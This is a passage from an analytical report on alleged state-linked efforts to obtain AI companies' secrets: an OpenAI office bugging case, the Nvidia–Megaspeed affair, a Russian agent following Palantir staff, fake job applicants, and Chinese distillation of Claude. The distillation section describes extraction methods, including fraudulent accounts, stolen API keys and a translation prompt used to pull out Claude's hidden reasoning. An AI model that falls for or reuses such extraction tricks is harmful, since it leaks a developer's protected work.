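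A recording of executives discussing a decision could reveal which options they rejected, how confident they were and who disagreed. Someone who breaks into the company's network may not find this in written records, because executives often talk a decision through before anyone writes about it and may deliberately keep the most sensitive parts out of emails. The posts taken from OpenAI's forum in 2023 presumably contained some frank discussion, but the staff who wrote them knew that colleagues would read them.

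A microphone also picks up visitors. A government official might describe a department's concerns, or a supplier might say how many chips it can deliver, without putting it in a message to OpenAI. Breaking into OpenAI's network would not necessarily reveal any of this, and the visitors' own systems might be much harder to enter.

The company's digital defenses would offer little protection against a recording device. Encryption protects messages sent between computers, but it does not protect what people say aloud in a meeting. A recorder that takes only power from a television and saves sound to a card does not need the office network, so there may be no suspicious login or transfer to notice. A recorder that transmits is easier to find, but only if someone searches for it with radio equipment.

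Bugging has serious disadvantages for a spy, however. Somebody has to enter the building, hide the device and perhaps return for it, whereas a hacker can work from a country that won't extradite them. If somebody finds the device, it becomes evidence. It also covers only one room, and executives may meet elsewhere or discuss nothing useful to the spy.

Recordings from this room would have been more useful for learning OpenAI's plans than for copying its models. Nobody can read out model weights or tens of thousands of lines of code in a meeting, and executives are less likely than engineers to discuss the small details that make a training method work. The main exception is that a recording could have revealed a research idea simple enough to explain in a few sentences.

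### The evidence of a Saudi connection

Senior officials linked the case to national security from the start. When the Justice Department announced the arrest on October 13, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, promised to protect American intellectual property "from foreign threats". FBI Director Kash Patel called protecting American AI one of the bureau's highest counterintelligence priorities. Attorney General Todd Blanche referred to an alleged attempt "by a Saudi national" to steal sensitive communications. In these statements, none of the three officials accused Saudi Arabia of being behind the recorder.

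The specific allegations about Saudi Arabia came in a memo that prosecutors filed on October 18, asking a judge to keep Alfozan in custody. According to the Reuters report that Deccan Chronicle ran as *Ex-OpenAI Employee Accused of Planting Device Had Saudi Backing* (2026), prosecutors were arguing that he might flee, though the headline could suggest that Saudi Arabia had backed the bugging. A defendant's money and powerful friends abroad matter to that argument whether or not those friends knew anything about the alleged crime.

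According to *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, prosecutors said Alfozan was in "frequent communication" with the member of the royal family, whom they did not name. The royal had repeatedly tried to recruit him to a new AI venture in Saudi Arabia, they said. In WhatsApp messages, Alfozan allegedly replied that he would not leave OpenAI until his stock had vested. Prosecutors said he was also exploring other jobs in the kingdom.

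These messages are weak evidence of spying. Hiring Alfozan away from OpenAI would seem to remove him from the place where he could have been a source. A new AI company might still have valued an employee who knew OpenAI's plans, and he might have collected information about them to make himself more attractive, whether or not anyone asked him to. Prosecutors have not publicly alleged either possibility. The Saudi royal family is also very large, and without a name it is impossible to tell whether this member had any role in the government.

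His prominence may explain some of the contact. In *Man Accused of Bugging OpenAI Said Elon Musk Was His Role Model*, Dellinger (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that he was one of the few Saudis working in Silicon Valley, perhaps the only one at OpenAI, and that he socialized with senior Saudi officials. A country trying to build its own AI industry would probably have approached someone like him anyway.

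Alfozan had a one-way ticket to Riyadh for October 12, with his wife and infant son. The Associated Press reports that he booked the flight himself, but The Jerusalem Post's November article says the Saudi government booked it, which would suggest that the state was more involved in the family's earlier plans. The day after the FBI arrested him, his wife and son left on new one-way tickets that prosecutors say a Saudi military official booked and paid for. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* adds that these were in business class.

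Governments often help the families of citizens arrested abroad, but one would expect the help to come from a consulate rather than a military official. The purchase suggests that someone in the Saudi state cared what happened to Alfozan's family. Because it happened after the arrest, it is very weak evidence about whether anyone in Saudi Arabia had known about the recorder beforehand.

At a hearing on October 19, Magistrate Judge Alex Tse questioned a letter in which the Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to pay Alfozan's entire bail. Tse asked whether the offer would apply "even if I set it at $10 million" and said it seemed like "a blank check". The letter is the closest thing to a public Saudi response, as no Saudi official appears to have commented publicly on the accusation. The Saudi embassy did not immediately reply when Reuters asked about the charge.

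### The defense, and the judge's change of mind

*OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect 'came to the US with a dream'* (Combs, 2026) reported the first public response from Alfozan's lawyers, who asked the public to withhold judgment. In court filings, they argued that the trip to Riyadh was for about two months of paternity leave after the birth of Alfozan's son, who is a US citizen. They said Alfozan had lived in the United States for 15 years, had been a permanent resident since 2020, had a citizenship interview scheduled for November and had always planned to return.

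They also pointed out that he had bought the tickets more than two weeks before the alleged installation. This is good evidence that he did not arrange the trip in a panic after OpenAI found the recorder. It is weaker evidence on whether he planned the bugging, because the FBI alleges that he was asking about meeting rooms from about mid-August, possibly before he bought the tickets.

Prosecutors noted that Saudi Arabia has no extradition treaty with the United States and said Alfozan had been "mere days" from absconding. His lawyers offered to secure a bond with his own assets and the consulate's support, according to EconoTimes' *Judge Denies Former OpenAI Engineer Bail Despite $1 Million Asset Pledge* (2026). The consulate's offer may well have hurt him, given Tse's reaction. Tse ordered him held, citing a "significant" risk that he would not appear in court, according to Al-Monitor's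 *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026).

On November 17, Chhabria set the trial for January 20, 2027, after the defense asked for a speedy one. Constantin (2026) reported in *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* that Chhabria was worried the defense was not getting all the evidence it should, and that prosecutors had until November 24 to hand over FBI reports. The two sides were also arguing over whether the defense could use Anthropic's Claude to review evidence.

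On November 24, Tse reversed his decision and agreed to release Alfozan on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and an order to stay in Northern California. Alfozan would put up $500,000, and three longtime friends would guarantee the rest, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). The consulate was not among the reported guarantors.

According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026), which relays CNBC's reporting, Alfozan's lawyer, David Rizk, wrote that prosecutors had admitted finding "no new evidence" that his client was stealing trade secrets, and none to support "the speculation that he was acting as an unregistered foreign agent". Prosecutors answered that the motion wrongly assumed their investigation was complete. They still considered Alfozan a flight risk because of his resources and his ties to Saudi Arabia.

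"There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," Tse said at the hearing, adding that the government "doesn't have that". Prosecutors had described several ties to the Saudi government but lacked evidence that Alfozan was spying for Saudi Arabia, though Tse's "right now" leaves open that they might find some. The Jerusalem Post went too far in writing that they had presented no proof of ties to the Saudi government. No new charge appears to have become public since the hearing.

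The headline of Moon's article, published on the day of the hearing, was misleading in the other direction. It referred to an employee "who secretly recorded meetings" and applied "allegedly" only to his affiliation with the Saudi government. The recording is also an allegation, and nobody has shown publicly that the device captured a meeting.

### What a conviction would establish

The same prosecutors' office, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, previously accused three men of acting as illegal agents of Saudi Arabia by giving Saudi officials private information about Twitter users (*Two Former Twitter Employees And A Saudi National Charged In Plot*). To prove that offense, prosecutors generally have to show that the defendant agreed to act under a foreign government's direction or control. The Twitter case makes it reasonable to ask whether Saudi Arabia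 had a source at OpenAI. It also shows what kind of charge prosecutors could bring against Alfozan if they found enough evidence.

The charge he faces is much narrower. A conviction would mean that he deliberately used a device to intercept private conversations, or tried to. Prosecutors could prove that without showing that the recorder worked, that anyone else was going to hear the recordings, or that Saudi Arabia wanted them. Even proof that he meant to take the recordings to a new employer in Riyadh would not show that the Saudi government had asked for them.

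The alleged chatbot queries, if they were his, might suggest that he was working alone. An intelligence service could normally give its agent a finished recorder, and would probably tell him not to research one on his wife's account. But a service might prefer homemade equipment that nobody could trace to it, so the queries are only weak evidence against a state's involvement.

OpenAI found a recorder in a room where its executives met government officials, so somebody bugged the company even if the defendant is acquitted. If an employee with no authority to enter that room could plant the recorder, an employee recruited by a foreign government probably could have too.

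## Nvidia's chief executive, Palantir staff and false job applicants

About two weeks after the Justice Department announced Alfozan's arrest, the New York Times reported that US officials suspected that a business contact of Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, was working for Chinese intelligence. In November 2026, prosecutors announced charges against a Russian man accused of stalking employees of a company that appears to be Palantir, which makes data-analysis and AI software. Anthropic, the only AI lab among the three companies, has said the least about what happened. Before its shares began trading that month, it disclosed that people had applied for jobs there under false identities.

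### The suspicions about Megaspeed

The business contact was Alice Huang, also known as Huang Le, an executive of the Singapore data center company Megaspeed who is not related to Jensen Huang. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang was targeted by a Chinese spy* (Deutscher, 2026) cites an October 29 Times report that she had "developed a close relationship" with him. US authorities believed she was a Chinese asset, someone who secretly helps an intelligence service.

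About two years earlier, a US Commerce Department official visited a Megaspeed data center in Malaysia and found Nvidia chips in boxes instead of server racks, which raised suspicions that the company planned to ship them elsewhere. The department opened an investigation, and Megaspeed then reportedly removed Alice Huang's name from corporate documents that had listed her as managing director. In 2025 she reportedly arranged for the company to buy about $2 billion of Nvidia chips. The Times' sources said these were for data centers in Malaysia and Indonesia that customers in China appeared to be using.

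Later, *The Pentagon is reportedly ramping up economic warfare and espionage* (Ma, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that US officials believed China's Ministry of State Security, its main civilian intelligence agency, had recruited her. The New York Times reported that surveillance had revealed her passing information to China.

Intercepted messages could be much better evidence than TA419's choice of targets, which links that group to China. But no official has published any, and the public accounts come from anonymous sources. The content of the information also matters. The person who appears to own Megaspeed lives in China, according to Deutscher, so one of its executives would have had ordinary reasons to discuss chip purchases with people there.

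Newsroom America's *Nvidia Board Opens Independent Investigation Into Reports CEO Jensen Huang Was Target* (2026) reported that China called the allegations "baseless vilification and smearing". It also reported that Newsweek had noted that nobody had proved Alice Huang was a spy or had gained any advantage for Beijing. No prosecutor appears to have charged her with spying. Singapore's authorities detained her in 2025, and EconoTimes' *Nvidia Board Opens Inquiry as Singapore Police Investigate Megaspeed* (2026) reported that police there were investigating her company.

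### Jensen Huang's admission, resignation and return

An Nvidia spokesperson at first told the Times that the two executives' interactions were "not unusual or unexpected", since chief executives meet customers. The spokesperson added that customers like Megaspeed received ordinary business information and no sensitive trade secrets.

On November 8, Jensen Huang told employees that he had been unfaithful to his wife. His email, Nvidia's *A Message to Our Company*, does not name anyone, but newspapers reported it as an admission of an affair with Alice Huang. He wrote that he supported an investigation of the national security concerns and was committed to protecting Nvidia. He did not explicitly deny having shared confidential information, but nobody has publicly shown that he did. The officials who briefed President Trump on the matter in 2025 reportedly believed that he had not known she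 was gathering information for China.

The admission makes Nvidia's first answer less reassuring. Even if Megaspeed received only ordinary business information as a customer, a chief executive might privately tell someone close to him much more.

Nvidia's board opened the investigation on the day of the email. Before the investigators began work, the board said it had "no reason to believe" that anyone had compromised national security or Nvidia's secrets. Two days after the email, the independent directors hired Joon H. Kim, a former acting US attorney in New York, to lead the investigation.

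Jensen Huang resigned as president, chief executive and director on November 12. *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the board's chair later said the board did not intend to bring him back. On November 22, Trump publicly urged Nvidia to reinstate him, and the next day the board voted unanimously to return him to all three positions, which he still holds.

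Nvidia said the board was satisfied with Huang's candor and that "input from senior levels of the United States government" had made it confident that his return posed no national security risk. Trump said the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang, according to *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026).

It is unclear from these statements whether Chinese intelligence targeted him, because a spy can target someone who breaks no law and suspects nothing. The government's input is also hard to weigh because the president had just called for the result. The board did not wait for its investigators to finish, though it says their work will continue.

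Other inquiries are under way. House committee chairs proposed a briefing for November 18, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Board Names Investigators as Lawmakers Question Huang's Contacts* (2026). A week after that date, CBS News' *A look at the investigations involving Nvidia, Jensen Huang and Megaspeed* reported that lawmakers and states were questioning whether Nvidia had skirted export rules.

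### Chips and influence

Most of the reporting is about access to chips. Megaspeed bought more than $4.8 billion worth from Nvidia in two years, according to Ma. Yildirim (2026), in *Nvidia Intervened in US Government Probe*, cited a report by the technology publication The Information that the affair had helped at least $7.5 billion worth of chips reach Chinese companies despite export controls. The two figures may cover different periods or buyers.

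Megaspeed denies smuggling chips, and Nvidia says an investigation in 2025 debunked the allegations. Trump nevertheless told Nvidia to continue investigating its own compliance with export controls. If Chinese customers only rented computing power in Malaysia or Indonesia, the chips would not have been smuggled into China. It is also unclear how much the relationship contributed to the sales, since Nvidia would have wanted to sell billions of dollars' worth of chips to a fast-growing customer anyway.

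The evidence about influence is also ambiguous. Bloomberg reported that in late summer 2025, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, called a senior Commerce Department official to ask whether the department's export control bureau had been involved in Alice Huang's detention. Bloomberg also reported that bureau staff afterwards faced restrictions on investigating Megaspeed and had to send any requests to Nvidia through that official.

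Nvidia told Bloomberg that Teter had not known about the affair. If the report is accurate, it is mainly evidence of Nvidia's influence on the US government, not of China's influence on Nvidia. Jensen Huang has also argued for looser limits on chip sales to China, but he had a strong commercial reason to do so because China was once one of Nvidia's most important markets.

The case is only marginally relevant because none of these reports alleges that Alice Huang sought model weights, training methods or anything else from an AI lab. It still matters to the labs' secrets, since stolen weights are of little use without suitable chips. Nvidia's chief executive presumably also knows a lot about how many chips the big labs are ordering, which would help a rival government estimate what they plan to train. No report says she asked him about chip orders.

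### The man who followed Palantir's employees

On November 18, 2026, the Department of Justice's *Russian National Indicted for Acting as a Foreign Agent of Russia* (2026) announced four charges against Igor D'iu: acting as an undeclared agent of a foreign government, conspiring to do so, stalking across state lines, and fraud involving identity documents. The indictment does not name the company whose employees he allegedly followed. *Russian charged with spying on Palantir employees for Moscow* (Martin, 2026) identified it as Palantir, which fits the indictment's description of a large public company whose software Ukraine uses in its war with Russia.

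According to the court documents, D'iu's handlers recruited him through the messaging app Telegram. He traveled through Turkey to Mexico and crossed illegally into the United States in the summer of 2026. His handlers then told him to buy laptops, phones and other equipment, Miller reported in *Russian Accused of Surveilling US Tech Company Over Its Support of Ukraine*.

D'iu allegedly went to cafés near Palantir's office in Palo Alto and photographed the screens of employees' laptops. RAND's list of ways to acquire AI secrets includes a similar method, reading a screen over someone's shoulder. He also carried a laptop and Wi-Fi equipment that his handlers could control remotely to "collect data from any Company employees in range". They once had him leave the laptop at a particular place in the middle of the night and retrieve it later.

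His handlers also gave him profiles of particular employees, including one executive, that listed their relatives, home addresses, career histories and "strengths and weaknesses". D'iu allegedly knocked on doors while posing as a food delivery driver to check who lived there. Such information could help someone recruit, blackmail or frighten an employee. U.S. Attorney Craig Missakian described the operation as an attempt to "target and harass" the company's staff.

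The operation failed partly because D'iu was easy to notice when he followed people. Inquisitr's *Federal grand jury indicts Igor D'iu on Russia agent and stalking charges* (2026) reports that he pursued a female employee for nearly 30 miles on about September 3. She made illegal turns and ran a red light to get away, called 911 and found a police car. When the police traced his rented car and contacted him, he said he had wanted to ask her on a date. His handlers told him to leave California, but he came back several weeks later. Authorities arrested him on October 30.

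The FBI said the case fitted Russian intelligence's growing use of criminals and other "disposable agents". A trained officer might have followed the woman without her noticing, but D'iu was cheap, at three payments of $15,000, and his arrest probably did his handlers little harm.

It is unclear whether the handlers got any useful information. The photographs may show something confidential. The filings do not show whether the operation obtained any employee data, and they describe no break-in to Palantir's own systems.

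### How firm is the Russian link?

Prosecutors have made a more direct accusation against D'iu than against Ding or Alfozan by charging him with being a foreign government's agent. Roman Rozhavsky of the FBI said the Russian government had "recruited, directed, and funded" him. To convict him on that charge, prosecutors will generally have to prove foreign direction or control, which they did not have to prove against Ding.

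The public evidence of a state link is suggestive. D'iu told investigators that his handlers said he was working for "the Motherland" and that they were targeting the company because it was helping Ukraine. His account is good evidence of what they told him, but he was recruited through a messaging app and may not have known who they were.

The payments are also consistent with criminal involvement. D'iu photographed a dollar bill and sent its serial number to his handlers, and the courier checked the number on the bill before handing over the cash. Martin noted that British investigators had documented the same method among couriers for Russian money-laundering networks. The handlers could have been intelligence officers who used such a network, or criminals the Russian government had hired. Criminals acting only for themselves would have a less obvious reason to spend so much money watching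 Palantir's staff.

D'iu remained in custody when prosecutors announced the indictment, and his next hearing was scheduled for November 24. No court is known to have ruled on the allegations.

According to prosecutors, his instructions were about the war. Palantir's AI software may have made the company more useful to Ukraine, but prosecutors have not alleged that Russia wanted to copy the software. If armed forces came to depend on an AI lab's models, the lab could attract similar attention, even from a government with no interest in building its own.

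### Job applicants under false identities

In a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before its shares began trading, Anthropic wrote that it had been a target of "individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected more such applicants. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) quoted the sentence. Anthropic described something that had already happened, whereas many of the dangers companies list in such filings are hypothetical.

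The sentence does not specify a country, a number or whether Anthropic hired any of the applicants. A false applicant is not necessarily a state spy. Some people lie about their identity because they want to hold several jobs at once or lack permission to work in a country, and a competitor could also send someone.

North Korea runs the best-documented schemes of this kind. Its workers, many based in China or Russia, apply for remote technology jobs using stolen or invented identities. They may alter photographs, use AI to help with interviews, or have someone else appear on camera. The employer sends a laptop to an American address, where a paid helper connects it to the internet and installs software that lets the worker control it from abroad while appearing to log in from the United States.

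A house or office with many such computers is called a laptop farm. In July 2025, a US court sentenced Christina Chapman, who ran one in Arizona, to eight and a half years in prison. The Justice Department said her scheme had helped North Korean workers get jobs at more than 300 American companies and generated more than $17 million.

The main purpose is to raise money for North Korea's government, which is under heavy international sanctions and takes most of what the workers earn. In 2024, a United Nations panel reported an estimate that the work brings in $250 million to $600 million a year. A worker who is there for the wages has good reason to do the job properly and avoid attention, so an employer that looks only for stolen files may not notice anything wrong.

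The job also gives the worker access to the employer's systems. In January 2025, the FBI warned that North Korean workers had copied companies' code and, after employers discovered them, had threatened to release it unless the companies paid. A worker who took the job for the wages could also pass that access to North Korean hackers.

In 2024, KnowBe4, a company that trains people to recognize cyberattacks, disclosed that it had hired a North Korean as a software engineer for its internal AI team. The applicant had passed four video interviews and a background check using a stolen American identity. KnowBe4 noticed the deception when the new hire's laptop began loading malware, and said that the worker had not gained access to its systems.

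The Justice Department said in June 2025 that someone in a North Korean worker scheme had accessed files at a California defense contractor that develops AI-powered equipment between January and April 2024. The stolen data included military technical information under US export controls. The department did not report a theft of model weights, and whoever took the data may have been more interested in the contractor's military work than in its AI.

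No leading AI lab appears to have publicly confirmed employing a North Korean worker. Anthropic has reported that North Koreans misused Claude to pass coding tests and do their jobs at other technology companies.

A lab can make the usual scheme harder by requiring new employees to collect their laptops in person and work in its offices. That would not stop an applicant who got someone else to show up in their place, much as Ding had a colleague scan his badge at Google.

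## Mass copying of model outputs by Chinese AI companies

Chinese AI companies have collected far more material from American labs than any hacker or false job applicant in the public record, mostly by putting questions to Claude, ChatGPT and other models. They then trained their own models on the answers, a practice called distillation. In September 2026 Anthropic reported nearly 200 million exchanges in five recent campaigns against Claude, according to Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026). There is good evidence that the copying happened, but much less evidence that the Chinese government was involved.

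### How distillation works

Suppose a developer's model is bad at questions about time. The developer asks a stronger model when a train will arrive if it leaves at 14:40 and takes 95 minutes. The stronger model's answer adds an hour to get 15:40, then the other 35 minutes to get 16:15. The weaker model might have added 95 to 1440 as if they were ordinary numbers and answered 15:35. The developer saves the question with the stronger model's answer, then does the same with thousands of other questions.

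Training makes the weaker model more likely to produce the saved answers. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to each correct next word. If it gives "16:15" a 2% chance, the error is about 3.9. If training raises that to 90%, the error falls to about 0.1. With enough varied examples, the model should also get better at questions it has never seen.

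AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a 2024 case in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and had another OpenAI model translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages, to train a model from the Chinese technology company Alibaba.

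A strong model can also grade another model's answers. The developer's weaker model attempts a problem several times, the strong model scores the attempts, and training reinforces the better ones. The weaker model can then improve without copying the strong model's wording.

Distillation passes on only the skills that the questions cover, usually in a weaker form, whereas stolen weights contain all of a model's abilities. The developer doing the copying must also already have a decent model and the chips and engineers to train it. The answers do not reveal the copied model's code or how its makers trained it.

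Distillation has an advantage over a single theft of model weights because the copying company can repeat it whenever a better model comes out. When Anthropic released a new model while the Chinese company MiniMax was copying an older one, MiniMax moved nearly half of its requests to the new model within 24 hours.

### What the American labs reported

The accusations began with DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model surprised American developers in early 2025. According to Just Security, Microsoft's researchers had already seen people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API, which lets software send requests to its models. OpenAI began raising the matter privately soon after R1 came out.

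On February 12, 2026, OpenAI sent a memo to the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. In it, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American labs' work, the Taipei Times reported. OpenAI said that people using accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions, using outside routing services that hid where requests came from. According to extracts from the memo in The News, OpenAI also said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect answers automatically.

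Google's threat intelligence group reported similar attempts to copy its Gemini models and said such attacks had increased over the previous year. In testimony to the House that April, Mahmood, of the America First Policy Institute, listed Google and Elon Musk's xAI among the labs that had accused Chinese companies.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts between them. Constantin's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic told two senators in June that Alibaba had run a larger campaign from April to June.

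| Company | Date of accusation | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February 2026 | More than 150,000 | No separate figure |
| Moonshot AI | February 2026 | More than 3.4 million | Hundreds |
| MiniMax | February 2026 | More than 13 million | No separate figure |
| Alibaba | June 2026 | Nearly 29 million | About 25,000 |

DeepSeek's seemingly small total is 30 times the number of answers that the Shanghai researchers selected. Its requests also seem well chosen. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers and write out, step by step, the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer. All three companies accused in February targeted some of Claude's most distinctive skills, such as coding and using software tools.

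In September, Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, an average of about 1.6 million a day. This period overlaps with the one in the June letter, so adding the two totals could count some exchanges twice. *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek* (Сизов, 2026) describes one trick from the September report. Anthropic normally shows users only a summary of Claude's reasoning, so someone told Claude that it was an expert translator and asked it to translate its preceding "working memory" into Japanese.

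Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers, which must make exact counting difficult. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that some of the attackers in the September report used stolen credit cards and illegally obtained API keys, which give software access to a customer's account. Some also secretly passed their own customers' requests to Claude, so people who thought they were using a Chinese model may have received Claude's answers.

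### How strong is the evidence of copying?

Anthropic said it had high confidence in its February attributions. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched details of Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. The timing of MiniMax's campaign fitted the company's published product plans. This evidence is more direct than most of the evidence about who sent the SweetSpecter and TA419 emails, but Anthropic described its records without publishing them. Anthropic also competes with these companies, and it used the campaigns to argue for export controls on chips, which it already supported.

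Some evidence of copying comes from China. According to the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, a team led by academics at the Chinese Academy of Sciences got Chinese models to drop their usual descriptions of themselves. Alibaba's Qwen-Max then identified itself as Claude, and DeepSeek-V3 named OpenAI as its creator. A model could learn such answers from chatbot output posted online, so the test does not prove deliberate copying. But Alibaba researchers wrote in an April 2025 paper that they had used OpenAI's models to generate training material for smaller Qwen models.

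In a September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI went further than the labs had, calling distillation the "critical core" of how six companies develop models. They added StepFun and Z.AI to the four companies that Anthropic had accused by June. Some of the advisory's details cannot be right. It says DeepSeek copied GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 and used the data to help train V3 and R1. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, months after R1 came out. The advisory also lists GPT-oss-20b among the models Moonshot copied, although OpenAI had published that model for anyone to use. These mistakes do not undermine the general accusation, but they are a reason not to rely on the advisory for which company copied which models.

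People also disagree about how much the copying helped. A US official told Reuters that Washington considered industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

A delay at Z.AI suggests that distillation matters quite a lot to Chinese progress. According to an anonymous source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the company planned to release its next flagship model in November 2026 but had not done so by late that month, partly because American labs had become better at preventing distillation. Z.AI did release a smaller model that month, which it said could match much bigger ones thanks to a new design. Distillation and the companies'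 own design work could therefore each explain part of Chinese progress.

### Washington's response

On April 23, 2026, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief science and technology adviser, accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of deliberate campaigns to copy American models, WYSU (2026) reported. He wrote in his memo that the government would share information with American AI companies and help them coordinate. According to TechRadar, the State Department also sent its diplomats a cable that mentioned Moonshot and MiniMax and asked them to raise the subject with other governments.

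In July, Kratsios accused Moonshot of building its new Kimi K3 model by distilling Anthropic's Fable. He wrote that legitimate distillation plays "a vital role" in open AI development but that he objected to large-scale covert copying, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). US officials also met Chinese regulators in Chengdu that month and warned them that some of the copying could amount to intellectual property theft. The Chinese side said it was open to acting against such theft but made no concrete commitments, a US official told Reuters.

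The September advisory was mostly practical. It advised American labs to watch for new accounts that immediately reached their usage limits and to exchange information with cloud providers. It also suggested subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers to make the copied data less useful. This could work, but a lab that suspected the wrong account would be giving a paying customer worse answers without telling them.

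The toughest measure so far restricts access to chips. Since November 19, companies have needed US licenses for certain sales of computing power from overseas data centers to Chinese customers. This should also make distillation harder, because training on another model's answers still takes a lot of computing power. No US prosecution of any of the six companies over distillation appears to be public.

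### Theft or common practice?

DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about OpenAI's memo, and Alibaba did not respond to questions about its researchers' papers. The Chinese government has given the fullest answers. Its embassy in Washington called the April accusations "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. In September, the Ministry of Commerce said the American claims were groundless and had no legal basis. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies.

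In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*, an earlier statement translated by CSET, the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models but also argued that the practice is widespread in both countries. Both claims could be true, but the second makes the denial less convincing.

The ministry is right that distillation is common. American labs use it to make small, cheap versions of their own models, and Reuters wrote that it is not illegal. A developer who pays for a model's answers and trains on them may have broken only the terms of service, since OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using their models' output to build competing models. The lab still has its model and has been paid for the answers. American labs also trained their models on enormous amounts of other people's writing, often without asking, so many people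 have little sympathy for their complaint.

American companies have also built on Chinese models. Fortune (2026) reported that Anysphere, the American company behind the coding tool Cursor, had acknowledged basing a leading product on Moonshot's K2.5. But Moonshot had released K2.5 for others to build on, whereas Anthropic had not agreed to let anyone copy Claude.

Supporters of the accusations reply that the scale and the deception make this different from ordinary distillation. The deception seems more important. A large number of requests makes the copying more useful to the copier and more damaging to the lab, but it does not make a permitted use forbidden. Thousands of false accounts, created to get around a ban on access from China, show that the companies knew Anthropic would have refused them. Paying with stolen credit cards is a crime whatever the buyer does with the answers. "Fraud"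 seems a fair word for some of the methods Anthropic described, though it is still debatable whether the distillation itself is "theft".

### What connects the campaigns to the Chinese state

None of this shows that the Chinese government was involved. Anthropic wrote that foreign labs, "including those subject to the control of the Chinese Communist Party", could use distillation to get around the purpose of export controls. It did not say which labs it meant or present evidence that the party had ordered any of the copying.

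The American agencies' allegation that the Chinese government knew about the distillation is very plausible. Chinese researchers had described some distillation of American models in published papers, and US officials had complained to Chinese regulators in person two months before the advisory. In the advisory, the agencies described distillation as critical to the companies' own development of models. CyberScoop misreported this as a claim that distillation was a critical part of China's AI industrial policy, which suggested a larger role for the state.

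Chinese policy encourages distillation. In January 2026, eight government agencies published a plan for AI in manufacturing that included support for it. The government documents Reuters reviewed contain no instruction to distill American models, and a factory could follow the advice by distilling a Chinese model.

The United States has designated Alibaba a "Chinese military company", a label that Alibaba is contesting and says has "no basis in fact or law", according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. Even if the label is accurate, it does not show that the military wanted Claude's answers. Jamestown has reported on Chinese research into distillation for military use. This suggests an interest in the technique, but not that the armed forces directed these companies.

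Two of the uses Anthropic described have some connection to state interests. DeepSeek had Claude write safe alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to avoid censored subjects. A company that sells a chatbot in China needs to make it avoid those subjects whether or not an official asks the company to use Claude. A campaign linked to Moonshot used Claude to analyze surveillance camera images. The police might want a product that does this, but so might shops and factories.

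Commercial motives explain most of what the companies did. They wanted Claude's coding and tool skills, which customers pay for, and put what they learned into competing products. Moonshot's backers include Alibaba, Tencent and the food delivery company Meituan, and it was reportedly considering a stock market listing in Hong Kong (Fortune, 2026). Its investors had strong reasons to want a better model quickly. Private ownership does not rule out government pressure, but the companies had enough commercial reason to act without it.

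Better evidence of state direction would be an official order, government money for the accounts, or rival companies pooling their answers at a ministry's request. Another sign would be a company collecting answers that had no use in its products and passing them to an intelligence service. No such evidence has become public. The agencies may have secret evidence, but if it showed that Beijing had directed the campaigns, they would probably have accused the government of more than knowing about them.

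Whether the copying belongs in a record of state-linked targeting therefore depends on how broadly one reads the term. If it means attempts by, for or with the help of a government, the public evidence does not support including these campaigns, because it suggests only that the government probably knew about them, not that it helped. A looser reading would include companies whose government probably knows what they are doing, promotes the technique and benefits from the results. Linwei Ding's hope of state support was a similarly loose connection. On the looser reading, distillation is better counted separately from break-ins and spying, because including 200 million chatbot exchanges in the same count could make a handful of attempts to obtain labs' secrets look like an enormous campaign by the Chinese state.

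## Warnings from the Five Eyes and other Western security services

The US advisory on distillation was specific enough for Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, to list the American models that each company had allegedly copied. That is unusual for a warning from security agencies, since most Western warnings about the theft of AI technology name neither the thief nor the victim.

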